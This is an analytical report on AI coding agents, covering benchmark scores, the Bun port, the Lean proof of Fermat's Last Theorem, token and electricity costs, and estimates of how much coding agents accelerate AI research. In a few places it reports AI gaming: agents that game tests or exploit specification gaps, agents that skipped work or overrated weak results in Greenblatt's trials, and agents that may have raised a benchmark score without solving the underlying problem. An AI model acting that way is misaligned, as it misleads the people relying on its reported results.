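These models scored within 8 points of one another on the old version but are spread over 22 points on the new one, so similar scores on moderately hard tasks can hide big differences on harder ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised the best score to 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Code quality is improving fast, though the strongest models still lose about half the marks.

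Agents score much higher when their code is judged only by tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* tested agents on 65 changes that the data company's engineers had made, nearly all in a code base of 43 million lines. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts, so a program's size is no longer much of an obstacle to changing it. Across the experiment, agents passed 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone but 55% when the change involved both Java and C++. Snowflake didn't ask its engineers whether they would have accepted the agents' code.

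If people read all the code, review can take far longer than writing. The Bun port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one person about 84 working weeks to read at 300 lines an hour. Sumner relied partly on checking that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes. This saves a lot of time, but it relies on AI to judge quality, which FrontierCode suggests is still a weakness.

### Trial in real use

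Some faults appear only when many people use a program. One of Bun's 19 regressions made it crash when it read certain text files with an odd number of bytes, and the test suite evidently included no such file. Before its stable release, the new Bun was used inside Claude Code for more than a month, on millions of devices according to Willison.

Automated tests can reproduce some of this experience. Sumner's team fed automatically generated input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, about 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. The team also looked for memory leaks by building the same project 2,000 times in a row, which fits weeks of normal use into a short run. The old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes, while the new one levelled off at about 609.

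Running many copies also helps find rare random faults. To be 95% confident that a program crashes less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs to run it for about 30,000 hours without a crash. That would take almost three and a half years on one machine, but 30 hours on 1,000 machines. More copies don't help find faults that depend on the calendar, such as a certificate that expires after 90 days, or on unusual equipment that the company doesn't have. Users may also need weeks to discover that a feature they asked for gets in their way.

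### Can mathematical proof replace testing?

The strongest reply to this argument is Drexler's idea that AI could write a proof of correctness alongside each program. Since a proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only one, much of the testing and review might disappear.

The recent proofs in Lean show how well this can work. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's agents began formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting its proof in Lean. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, but the agents finished in 11 days with only occasional guidance from people. They followed a known argument from 1995, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College London mathematician who leads the main human project to formalise the theorem.

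People could trust the result without reading the proof's 13 million lines. A separate check confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

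The project also came much closer than the Bun port to the speed at which models can write. It used about 6 billion output tokens in 11 days, almost nine times as many as the Bun port used in the same amount of time. At 68 tokens a second per agent, that is equivalent to about 93 agents writing without a break. The Bun port's output was equivalent to only 11, though it had up to 64 agents at work. iXBT mentions dozens of agents on this project, so they must have been writing nearly all the time, unless the model was faster than Fable 5. This suggests that quick, reliable checking removes most of the waiting. The 11 days don't include the earlier failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

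Companies already use proofs for some software. Amazon's cloud business runs an automatic solver about a billion times a day to check security settings for stored data, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Such solvers handle only simple logical statements. More general tools such as Lean can express almost anything, but they have been very hard for people to use. AI could make them much easier to use.

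However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. If the specification for sorting a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct. The specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times. The missing requirement is easy to spot for sorting, but a browser has thousands of such requirements, and an agent that games tests could also exploit a gap in a specification.

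The proof checker can be wrong as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made two ways of running the same code give different answers. The security company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, since anything follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed part of the bug within about three hours and the rest within five days. Errors in a widely used checker are rare and many people look for them, so a wrong specification is a much bigger danger in practice.

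Proof doesn't make code easy to maintain, either. The Fermat code is correct, but Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. METR found the same gap between correct and acceptable code in ordinary software.

How much time proof can save therefore depends on who has to write the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agreed on that line centuries ago. For a port, the specification can be that the new program behaves exactly like the old one, though it would then keep the old bugs. A new browser could start from published web standards. But many popular websites break those standards and people still expect them to work, so a browser proven to follow every rule could still fail on pages that work in Chrome.

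## What does generated code cost in money, electricity and chips?

AI agents have produced large software systems for roughly 15 to 30 cents a line at the token prices ordinary customers pay. Carlini reports that the agents that wrote Anthropic's 100,000-line C compiler read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of just under $20,000. That is 1,400 tokens written and 20 cents spent per line. The Bun port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the old program. According to Jovanović, GitHub spent roughly $120,000 on tokens to port the Copilot runtime, or less than 15 cents a line.

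| Project | Lines | Output tokens per line | Cost of tokens | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | 1,400 | $20,000 | $0.20 |
| Bun port | 535,496 (old program) | 1,290 | $165,000 | $0.31 |
| Copilot runtime port | Over 800,000 | — | $120,000 | Under $0.15 |
| Copy of gotree (MirrorCode) | 16,000 (old program) | — | $251 | $0.016 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 13 million | 460 | — | — |

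These figures depend on which lines are counted. Dividing by the new Bun's total of about 780,000 lines of Rust gives $0.21 a line, almost the same as for the C compiler. The Fermat proof looks economical partly because so much of it is boilerplate.

Gotree cost at most a tenth as much per line as the larger projects. It is a small program, the AI could compare its work with the original, and there was no team of reviewers to pay for. Mike Krieger of Anthropic also produced code cheaply when he ported an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Anthropic says the main part of the port used 27 million tokens, but doesn't say how many were input or output. If all were output, they would have cost $1,350 at the price of Anthropic's best model at the time, or less than a cent a line, excluding any charge for input. But Krieger ran the whole migration three times and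 threw away the first two results, so the full cost was presumably several times higher.

The decompiled *Call of Duty* has no published line count. Maurice Heumann estimates that the decompilation took 600 to 700 billion tokens, about eight times as many as Bun, but would have cost only $200,000 to $250,000 at API prices, the rates developers pay per token. He mostly used a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 5.

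### Why reading costs more than writing

Agents spend far more on reading than on writing. Sumner gives the number of tokens of each type for Bun, and Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* lists the launch prices of the model he used. Multiplying the token counts by those prices gives almost exactly his total cost.

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
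| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 | 21% |
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 | 36% |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 | 44% |
| Total | 78.6 billion | | $165,500 | |

The agents read 113 tokens for every token they wrote. Most of what they wrote was reasoning, reviews and code that other agents later replaced. At 10 tokens a line, writing the final 780,000 lines once would take 7.8 million tokens and cost $390.

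Output tokens were also a small part of the C compiler's bill. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model in the same series, costs $25 per million output tokens. If the price was the same for Opus 4.6, output tokens accounted for $3,500, or about 18% of the total.

Reading grows so large because the agent's record gets longer at every step and the model rereads all of it. If the record starts at b tokens and grows by a tokens per step, an agent that takes n steps reads this many tokens in total:

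n × b + a × n(n − 1) / 2

An agent that starts with a record of 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step reads about 7 million tokens in 100 steps and 24 million in 200. Two sessions of 100 steps would need only 14 million. But the second agent would first have to read the notes and relevant code at full price, so very short sessions waste money too. According to Tom's Hardware, Heumann had his agents summarise their records once the records were 42% full, instead of the usual 90%.

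Caching reduces the cost of this rereading. When a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, which the provider can store and reuse at the next step. If Sumner had paid the full input price for every token, Bun would have cost about $814,000, nearly five times the actual cost.

The stored numbers take up scarce memory, so providers delete them after a while. For OpenAI's models, the default is to delete them after 5 to 10 minutes without use, according to @IT's *トークンコストを10分の1に 「GitHub Copilot」はどう削減したのか* (2026), a Japanese report on Microsoft's attempts to reduce token costs. If an agent with a record of 125,000 tokens waits half an hour for a test, its next step might therefore cost $1.25 instead of $0.125 at Fable 5's prices. Microsoft switched to a setting that moves the numbers to slower storage and keeps them for up to 24 hours. After pauses of 40 to 60 minutes,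 GPT-5.4's earlier work was then still in the cache about ten times as often as before.

### What people would have cost

Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineer-years. The Pragmatic Engineer puts one year's base salary for a software engineer at a mid-tier American company at about $165,000. Salaries would have totaled about $495,000, or $0.92 a line, excluding benefits and office space. The agents took about a thirty-third of the time and cost about a third as much, so AI reduced this project's time far more than its cost.

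Other comparisons make AI look much cheaper. Anthropic says that migrating a million lines used to take four years and cost $3 to $4 million. That is $3 to $4 a line, about ten times Bun's cost per line. McConnell's average for a new system of 100,000 lines is 2,600 lines per person per year, which comes to $63 a line at the same salary of $165,000. That is more than 300 times the C compiler's cost per line, but McConnell's projects ended in finished products, which Anthropic's compiler is not.

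Token bills also leave out the pay of the people who directed the agents. Two weeks of a researcher's time at this salary would add about $6,300 to the C compiler's cost, nearly a third of its token bill. Toub's three weeks on the Copilot runtime would add about $9,500, or 8% of its token bill. Finishing the product can cost much more. If three engineers worked on Bun for the nine weeks between the merge and the stable release, their salaries would total about $86,000, over half of the token bill.

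### How prices have moved

The price of the tokens used in the Bun port fell by almost half within months. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives the leading models' prices in September 2026, and Anthropic lists prices for Fable 5.2, released in November. The table applies each model's prices to the port's tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of Bun's tokens |
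|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $83,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1 | $50 | $165,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $165,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $111,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $89,200 |

Prices are in dollars per million tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, the port would cost about $0.17 per original line. Most of the saving comes from cached input, which now costs a fifth of its earlier price. A stronger model might also need fewer attempts, although the table uses the same number of tokens for each model.

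Prices don't fall steadily. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, since companies charge more for their best models. Other models are much cheaper. Forkast lists DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those prices, Bun's tokens would cost about $11,000 even without a caching discount. But a weaker model might need many more tokens or never finish. Heumann's project showed that a good automatic check can make cheap models usable, so the check saves money as well as time.

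But Caldwell and U (2026), who work on Microsoft's coding tools, report in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* that in the company's own data, each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task than the one before. GPT-6 Astra was an exception in GitLab's tests, using 42.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its input tokens cost twice as much and its output tokens about 1.7 times as much. If the saving applied equally to every type of token, and prices for cached tokens followed the same pattern, a run with Astra would cost between 4% less and 15% more. Since Astra also solved fewer of GitLab's tasks, each solved task would cost 16% to 39% more.

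Customers also pay for speed. Fable 5's launch prices include a 50% discount for batches of requests that can wait, but this is little use to an agent that needs each answer before its next step. Anthropic's fast setting offers up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price. At double Fable 5.2's prices, the tokens for the Bun port would cost an extra $89,000. The fast setting would cut perhaps 26 of the 44 hours of pure writing in the 11-day project. A company in a race might pay that much to save a day, but most would do better to buy faster test machines.

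### Why the price is not the provider's cost

Tokens can sell for more or less than they cost to produce. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that Anthropic sells tokens at a profit, so the Bun port cost Anthropic less than $165,000.

Subscriptions often cost less than buying the same tokens at API prices. Heumann estimated that his 600 to 700 billion tokens would cost about €1,200 through flat-rate plans, less than a hundredth of the API price. Until June 2026, GitHub Copilot subscribers paid by the request, whether they asked a short question or left an agent running for hours. GitHub admitted that it was absorbing "much of the escalating inference cost" of heavy users, according to Jacobs's *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*. It then began charging by the token, though its $100 plan still included $200 worth of use.

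Prices also reflect shortages and competition. Forkast reports that Anthropic described Fable 5's high price as a temporary way to manage limited capacity. The price of cached input later fell from $1 to $0.25 while the other two prices stayed the same. That may reflect a more efficient design or just a commercial decision, and outsiders can't tell which from a price list. A project's token bill is therefore a good guide to what a customer would pay, but not to the chips and electricity it used.

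### How much electricity the Bun port used

The electricity for a project depends on how many tokens of each type the agents use:

E = (n_out × e_out + n_in × e_in + n_cached × e_cached) × h

Each n is the number of tokens of one type, and each e is the energy per token of that type. The factor h covers cooling and other losses in the data centre. It is about 1.1 for Google's data centres and higher for many others.

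Sumner doesn't report energy use, so the values of e have to come from studies of other models. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps in May 2025, including the energy used by AI chips, idle machines and cooling. It reported that this figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. But Google didn't say how many tokens the median prompt involves, and an agent's prompts are much longer than a typical chatbot question.

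Epoch AI's February 2025 estimate for GPT-4o is easier to convert to energy per token. Epoch assumes that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with two arithmetic operations per parameter. A 500-token answer then takes 100 trillion operations, or about one second on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 10% of its maximum rate. Including its share of the server and building, the chip draws about 1,050 watts, so the answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens.

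Reading takes less energy per token than writing because a chip can process many input tokens at once, though each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimated that a query with 10,000 input tokens uses about 2.5 watt-hours, or roughly 0.25 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

The low estimate below uses these values for Bun. The high estimate multiplies them by five because Fable 5 is presumably much larger than GPT-4o. The energy used by cached tokens is the least certain part, and prices are the only available guide to it. A cached token costs one fortieth as much as an uncached one for Fable 5.2 and cost one tenth as much for Fable 5, so the low estimate uses one fortieth as the energy ratio and the high estimate uses one tenth. Epoch AI's figures already include the overhead, so h is 1.

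| Type of token | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.4 MWh | 2.1 MWh |
| Uncached input | 1.5 MWh | 7.4 MWh |
| Cached input | 0.45 MWh | 9.0 MWh |
| Total | 2.3 MWh | 18.4 MWh |
| Per line of the old program | 4 Wh | 34 Wh |

Generating one line therefore used as much electricity as a third of a phone charge to a little over two charges. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the total electricity would cost between $230 and $1,850, or about 0.1% to 1% of the token bill. Even if the high estimate is ten times too low, electricity would account for about a ninth of the token bill.

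Running tests adds to the electricity used. A full run of Bun's tests has 142 groups across six platforms, and there were 135 runs, some of them cut short. If each group took 20 minutes on a machine drawing 100 watts, the tests used at most about 0.6 megawatt-hours.

Three engineers working for a year would use a similar amount of electricity to the agents. A computer and monitor drawing 100 watts for 2,000 hours a year use 0.2 megawatt-hours, or 0.6 for three engineers. Lighting, heating and cooling an office might bring the total to 6 to 9 megawatt-hours, which is within the range for the agents. But the agents used their electricity in 11 days, so their average power was between 9 and 70 kilowatts, compared with about 1 kilowatt for the engineers and their office. Finishing sooner requires more power at once, even if the total energy stays the same.

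### How many agents can one data centre run?

A data centre with one gigawatt of power could run between about 150,000 and 1.2 million agents writing nonstop. This assumes that each agent writes 68 tokens a second, which was roughly Fable 5's speed, and reads as much per written token as Bun's agents did. Each agent would then use about 6.5 kilowatts on the high estimate of energy per token, or 0.8 kilowatts on the low one. In practice, agents often have to wait. Bun's 64 agents wrote only as much as 11 nonstop agents would have, and at that pace the same data centre could support about six times as many.

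Memory sets a separate limit. The chips have to hold the model itself and the stored numbers for every agent that is currently writing:

agents per server = (M − W) / (L × c)

M is the server's memory, W is the memory the model takes up, L is the length of an agent's record in tokens, and c is the memory needed per token. There is good evidence for L from real use. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses a sample of GitHub Copilot's traffic from June 2026. The sample contained 761 million calls to a model and 95 trillion tokens, an average of about 125,000 tokens per call.

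For example, a server with eight GPUs and 1,500 gigabytes of memory has 1,000 gigabytes left after loading a 500-gigabyte model. In a conventional design with 80 layers, each token might need a third of a megabyte. An agent with a record of 125,000 tokens then needs about 41 gigabytes, so the server can hold 24 agents at once. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling, a gigawatt powers 62,500 such servers, which hold 1.5 million agents. The true number could differ by a factor of ten, since newer designs store much less per token and the largest models take up more memory. Still, this estimate is close to the top of the range based on energy, which is reassuring.

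A data centre of this size has far more capacity than any one program needs. At Bun's rates, translating a program the size of Chrome (31 million lines) would use between 135 and 1,070 megawatt-hours, which the data centre draws in 8 minutes to a little over an hour. Finishing in five days would take about 1,400 agents writing nonstop and 1 to 9 megawatts, less than 1% of the data centre's power. The tokens would cost about $5 million at Fable 5.2's prices. Writing a new browser would take more tokens than translating an old one, but even a tenfold increase would leave most of the data centre free.

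So chips and electricity are unlikely to limit how soon a large AI company can finish one system. They matter much more when thousands of teams build systems at the same time, or when one team tries hundreds of designs. AI companies also need these chips to train new models, run experiments and serve ordinary users.

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which in November 2026 projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. That would raise their average power use from 55 to 114 gigawatts, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase, or 44 gigawatts. A tenth of that 44 gigawatts could run between 700,000 and 5 million more coding agents nonstop at today's energy use per token. More efficient chips and models would raise that number, while larger models and longer records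 would lower it.

Getting power to the chips may be harder than generating it. The IEA expects delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. A developer with land and money may still have to wait years for a connection. These delays limit how fast the total number of agents can grow, though people can still use existing data centres to write software.

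### Does cheaper code mean less spending or more code?

When a product gets cheaper, total spending on it can go up. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for the engines. The same can happen with code. Suppose the price falls by a factor of f and people use f^ε times as much code, where ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. Total spending then changes by a factor of f^(ε − 1). If code becomes ten times cheaper and ε is 1.5, people use about 32 times as much and spend about three times as much. If ε is 0.5, they use about three times as much and spend about a third as much.

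The Bun port is an example of new demand. Sumner says that without AI his team would never have done it and would have kept fixing bugs in the old version. AI therefore added $165,000 of spending rather than replacing $495,000 of salaries. Anthropic's developers migrated ten code packages in one month, and the company says such projects no longer need an urgent reason.

People also discard more code when it is cheap to generate. Krieger kept only the third version of his port, and Heumann's advice about bad code is to "throw it away". This can be sensible, but it means some of the growth in token use goes into software that nobody uses.

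Total use has grown fast. GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, wrote that by February 2026 the company had to plan for 30 times its current scale, as quoted in TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot desktop released amid reliability and pricing concerns*. Traffic from agents strained GitHub's systems, which suffered hundreds of incidents. The Copilot sample that Liu and colleagues studied contains as many tokens as 1,200 Bun ports. If the sample spans the whole month, processing those tokens took an average of 4 to 31 megawatts, depending on the energy per token.

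Spending has grown as well. Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026) relays reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months and that an unnamed company spent $500 million after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude Code. The second story comes from an anonymous consultant, and both may reflect poor budgeting more than the value of the code.

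ε is hard to estimate from this growth because the models improved at the same time. A company may spend more on agents in 2026 because they can now do the work, even if the price per token hasn't changed. GitHub's switch to metered billing is better evidence about price alone, since the same people suddenly paid more for the same models. Some of them cut back or considered leaving. One developer, Henri Kinnunen, got through a productive day on $1.61 of credits by making small, deliberate changes, while another person used 21% of a month's credits in a day. Demand responds to price, but these individual stories don't show whether total spending rose or fell.

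Judging by the examples, spending will probably rise for now, because many software projects were previously too expensive to attempt. In the short run, the supply of chips limits how much more code people can get for their money. If demand rises faster than companies can install chips, customers face higher prices, slower service or limits on use. An AI company that runs its own models can avoid much of this by giving its own projects priority, so it might build a large system in days while its customers wait for capacity.

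## How much does fast coding speed up AI research?

An AI company that gives its own projects priority can use its coding agents to develop its next AI model. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as they had before October 2025.

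Some gap like this is to be expected. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much useful research, because some of the code is padding and some supports experiments that lead nowhere. Even if each researcher gets three times as much done, AI may improve less than three times as fast, because the company may not have enough chips to run three times as many experiments.

### Which parts of AI research are easily checked?

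Suppose a researcher suspects that language models would learn more from training examples in a different order. The researcher first judges whether the idea is worth testing. Someone then writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and works out whether any difference is real and would appear in a much larger model. The work also depends on infrastructure (the shared software that runs training on thousands of chips) and on people who collect data and build the practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error.

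In March 2026, Greenblatt of Redwood Research looked for AI research work that agents can check with little effort and that needs no new ideas. He concluded that not much AI research fully meets both conditions.

| Part of AI research | Easily checked work | Work that needs judgement or expensive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | — | Thinking of a promising change |
| Implementation | Fast code for a precisely described experiment or model design | Setting up an experiment well |
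| Experiments | Trying prompts and harnesses on a cheap benchmark; some very small training runs | Large training runs |
| Interpretation | — | Deciding what the results mean |
| Infrastructure | Well-specified internal tools | Tuning many parts of a full-scale training run |
| Data and practice tasks | Unclear | Unclear |

Fast coding most clearly speeds up implementation, because an agent can use a small model to check its optimized code against a slower version known to be correct. Tuning a full-scale training run looks similar but is harder to check, because checking the result takes an expensive experiment. Some of the changes also alter what the model learns, so an engineer has to judge whether the difference matters. Greenblatt is unsure about practice tasks because it is hard to tell whether a task is sound or how much harm many flawed tasks would do.

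He therefore expected that AI that was very good only at easily checked tasks would speed up research moderately before the company hit some other limit. He wasn't very confident of this because, as he understood it, a lot of current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would speed up a great deal.

### A ten-week research project

The made-up project below shows how the gain from fast coding shrinks. Its durations are only illustrative, since real ones vary a lot between projects.

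| Stage | Weeks at first | Coding ten times as fast | Experiments also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and planning the idea | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Writing code | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Running experiments | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| Interpreting the results | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7.3 | 5.55 |
| Speed-up | — | 1.4 | 1.8 |

By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make this project only 1.43 times as fast. The last column shows that the project becomes 1.8 times as fast if agents optimise the experiment's code to need half the computation, even if thinking and planning take just as long.

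The researcher can also start a second project while the first one's experiments run. Each project used to take 6.5 weeks of the researcher's own time and now takes 3.8, so the researcher can complete 1.7 times as many projects a year. But the company then needs 1.7 times as many chips for experiments, unless it also makes the experiments more efficient.

Cheap code also changes which projects are worth doing. Greenblatt expects researchers to try more complicated model designs that used to be too much trouble to build, and to mix different types of chips. They could also replace some large experiments with many small ones. As an extreme case, he imagines AI that completes easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is otherwise no better than the models of March 2026. He thinks AI research would still accelerate enormously, probably through very different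 methods from today's. The ten-week example leaves out such changes, so it probably understates the long-run effect of fast coding.

### From more code to more research

A note from METR (2026) tries to work out how much more research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code represents, allowing for the fact that people spend their time differently when coding gets easier. It reflects the opinion of Thomas Kwa, and others at METR disagree with it. The main formula is:

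U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the multiple by which each researcher's output grows, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. The formula becomes Amdahl's law when σ is 0, meaning no substitution is possible, and U = g^β when σ is 1.

Nobody has measured g at Anthropic, but a second formula connects it to M, the growth in code:

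M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M equal to 8, the two formulas give the following values of U.

| σ | Coding took half the time before AI | Coding took a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The value of σ hardly matters because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, an eightfold increase in the code researchers write implies a larger coding speedup, but a given coding speedup also accelerates research less. When β is one half, the eightfold increase implies that coding became 23 times as fast if σ is 0.5, compared with 5 times if σ is 2. The share of time that coding used to take matters far more than σ.

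The same reasoning counts against a strict bottleneck. If coding took up half of researchers' time and extra code were useless without more of everything else, they could usefully write at most twice as much code, however fast coding became, and would have no reason to write eight times as much.

These estimates assume that the additional code is as useful as the old code, which is doubtful. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If only half the new code is useful, M is 4, and the estimate for a researcher who used to spend half their time coding falls from 2.8 to 2. A commenter on Kwa's note gave an example in which AI made it cheaper and quicker to test product ideas in code, but the share of good ideas stayed about the same.

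### How good is AI's judgement in research?

Greenblatt tried to automate some small AI safety projects with a program that coordinates several agents. At first the agents skipped large parts of the work, which he mostly fixed with better instructions. After that, the biggest obstacle was their poor judgement, as they made weak choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. They still completed pieces of straightforward projects that would take a person a day to a few weeks, often by being far more thorough than necessary.

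He also gave the agents the harder problem of improving something in AI research that people had already optimised well. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. That was far less than similar agents had achieved on his easily checked software projects. The research agents were bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones deserved more time, so they mostly made small adjustments. They also wasted computation and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

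Greenblatt suspects that judgement comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He thinks pretraining is improving two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. AI would need judgement at least as good as that of the best human researchers to use expensive experiments as well as they do. In March, he thought such judgement was at least several years away at the current pace.

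Agents do much better when a research problem comes with a score. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studied how a weak model can train a stronger one. A score of 0% means the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Human researchers reached 23% in seven days, while the agents reached 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and $18,000 of computation.

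The "4x" in the title matches the ratio of the two scores, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. TokenFeed, a site that summarises AI news, reports that the agents' method failed outside the test setting and that Anthropic admitted the problem was unusually well suited to automation. The agents may have found a way to raise this particular score without learning much about the general problem.

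Newer models still have trouble with research that has no automatic score. Six models failed to meet Epoch AI's standards on its own work, but this is only indirect evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, because Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not train leading models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* has more direct evidence, using data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

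### Trials with software developers

The most careful measurements of how AI affects programmers are now out of date. In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

One likely reason is that AI-written code often needed a lot of repair at the time, as METR found when it reviewed an agent's solutions to tasks from the same trial. Repairing such code could easily take a developer more time than the agent had saved.

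METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, which is about 1.2 times as fast, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

The true gains were probably larger than measured. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the average gain. METR concluded that the new data was unreliable and decided to change the experiment. The second trial also predates the agents that ported Bun or wrote the C compiler.

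### What people say about their own productivity

Surveys are much easier to keep up to date, but the answers are hard to trust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but getting only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from the work. Value can rise less than speed if the extra tasks weren't important enough to do before. Participants also estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and a different group of people in that trial was slower with AI.

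Anthropic's staff report larger gains with each new model. Among those who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily, the median reported gain was 2x and the mean was above 3x, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan quoted on LessWrong. The model was released in November 2025. Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

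After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a larger model, it estimated the productivity gain at about four times. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff, without AI, could do four hours' work in every hour, at the same quality and without tiring. The speedup would apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thinks a gain this large is very unlikely.

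By October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of about 12 times from the company's best unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate comes partly from informal Slack polls. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

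### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, measures the progress of the models themselves. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to test results for unreleased models, figures on training computation and efficiency, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 key members of staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes much of the public version.

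The estimate of 1.9 comes from a trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, using its own version of an Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, this number has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's new models as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The number of index points that Anthropic gains per year has therefore nearly doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and uses a trend of 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15. The 1.9 figure does not mean that a typical Anthropic researcher gets 1.9 times as much done.

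Most of the METR staff on the project believe that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This is a broad judgement, based partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

METR's result includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to these newer models.

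The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out, but dprkay finds that the points also fit a jump followed by a trend only 1.63 times as steep as the old one. If there was such a jump, part of the 1.9 would not last, because a company that switches to a larger type of model may get a jump in its scores but can't count on another one every year.

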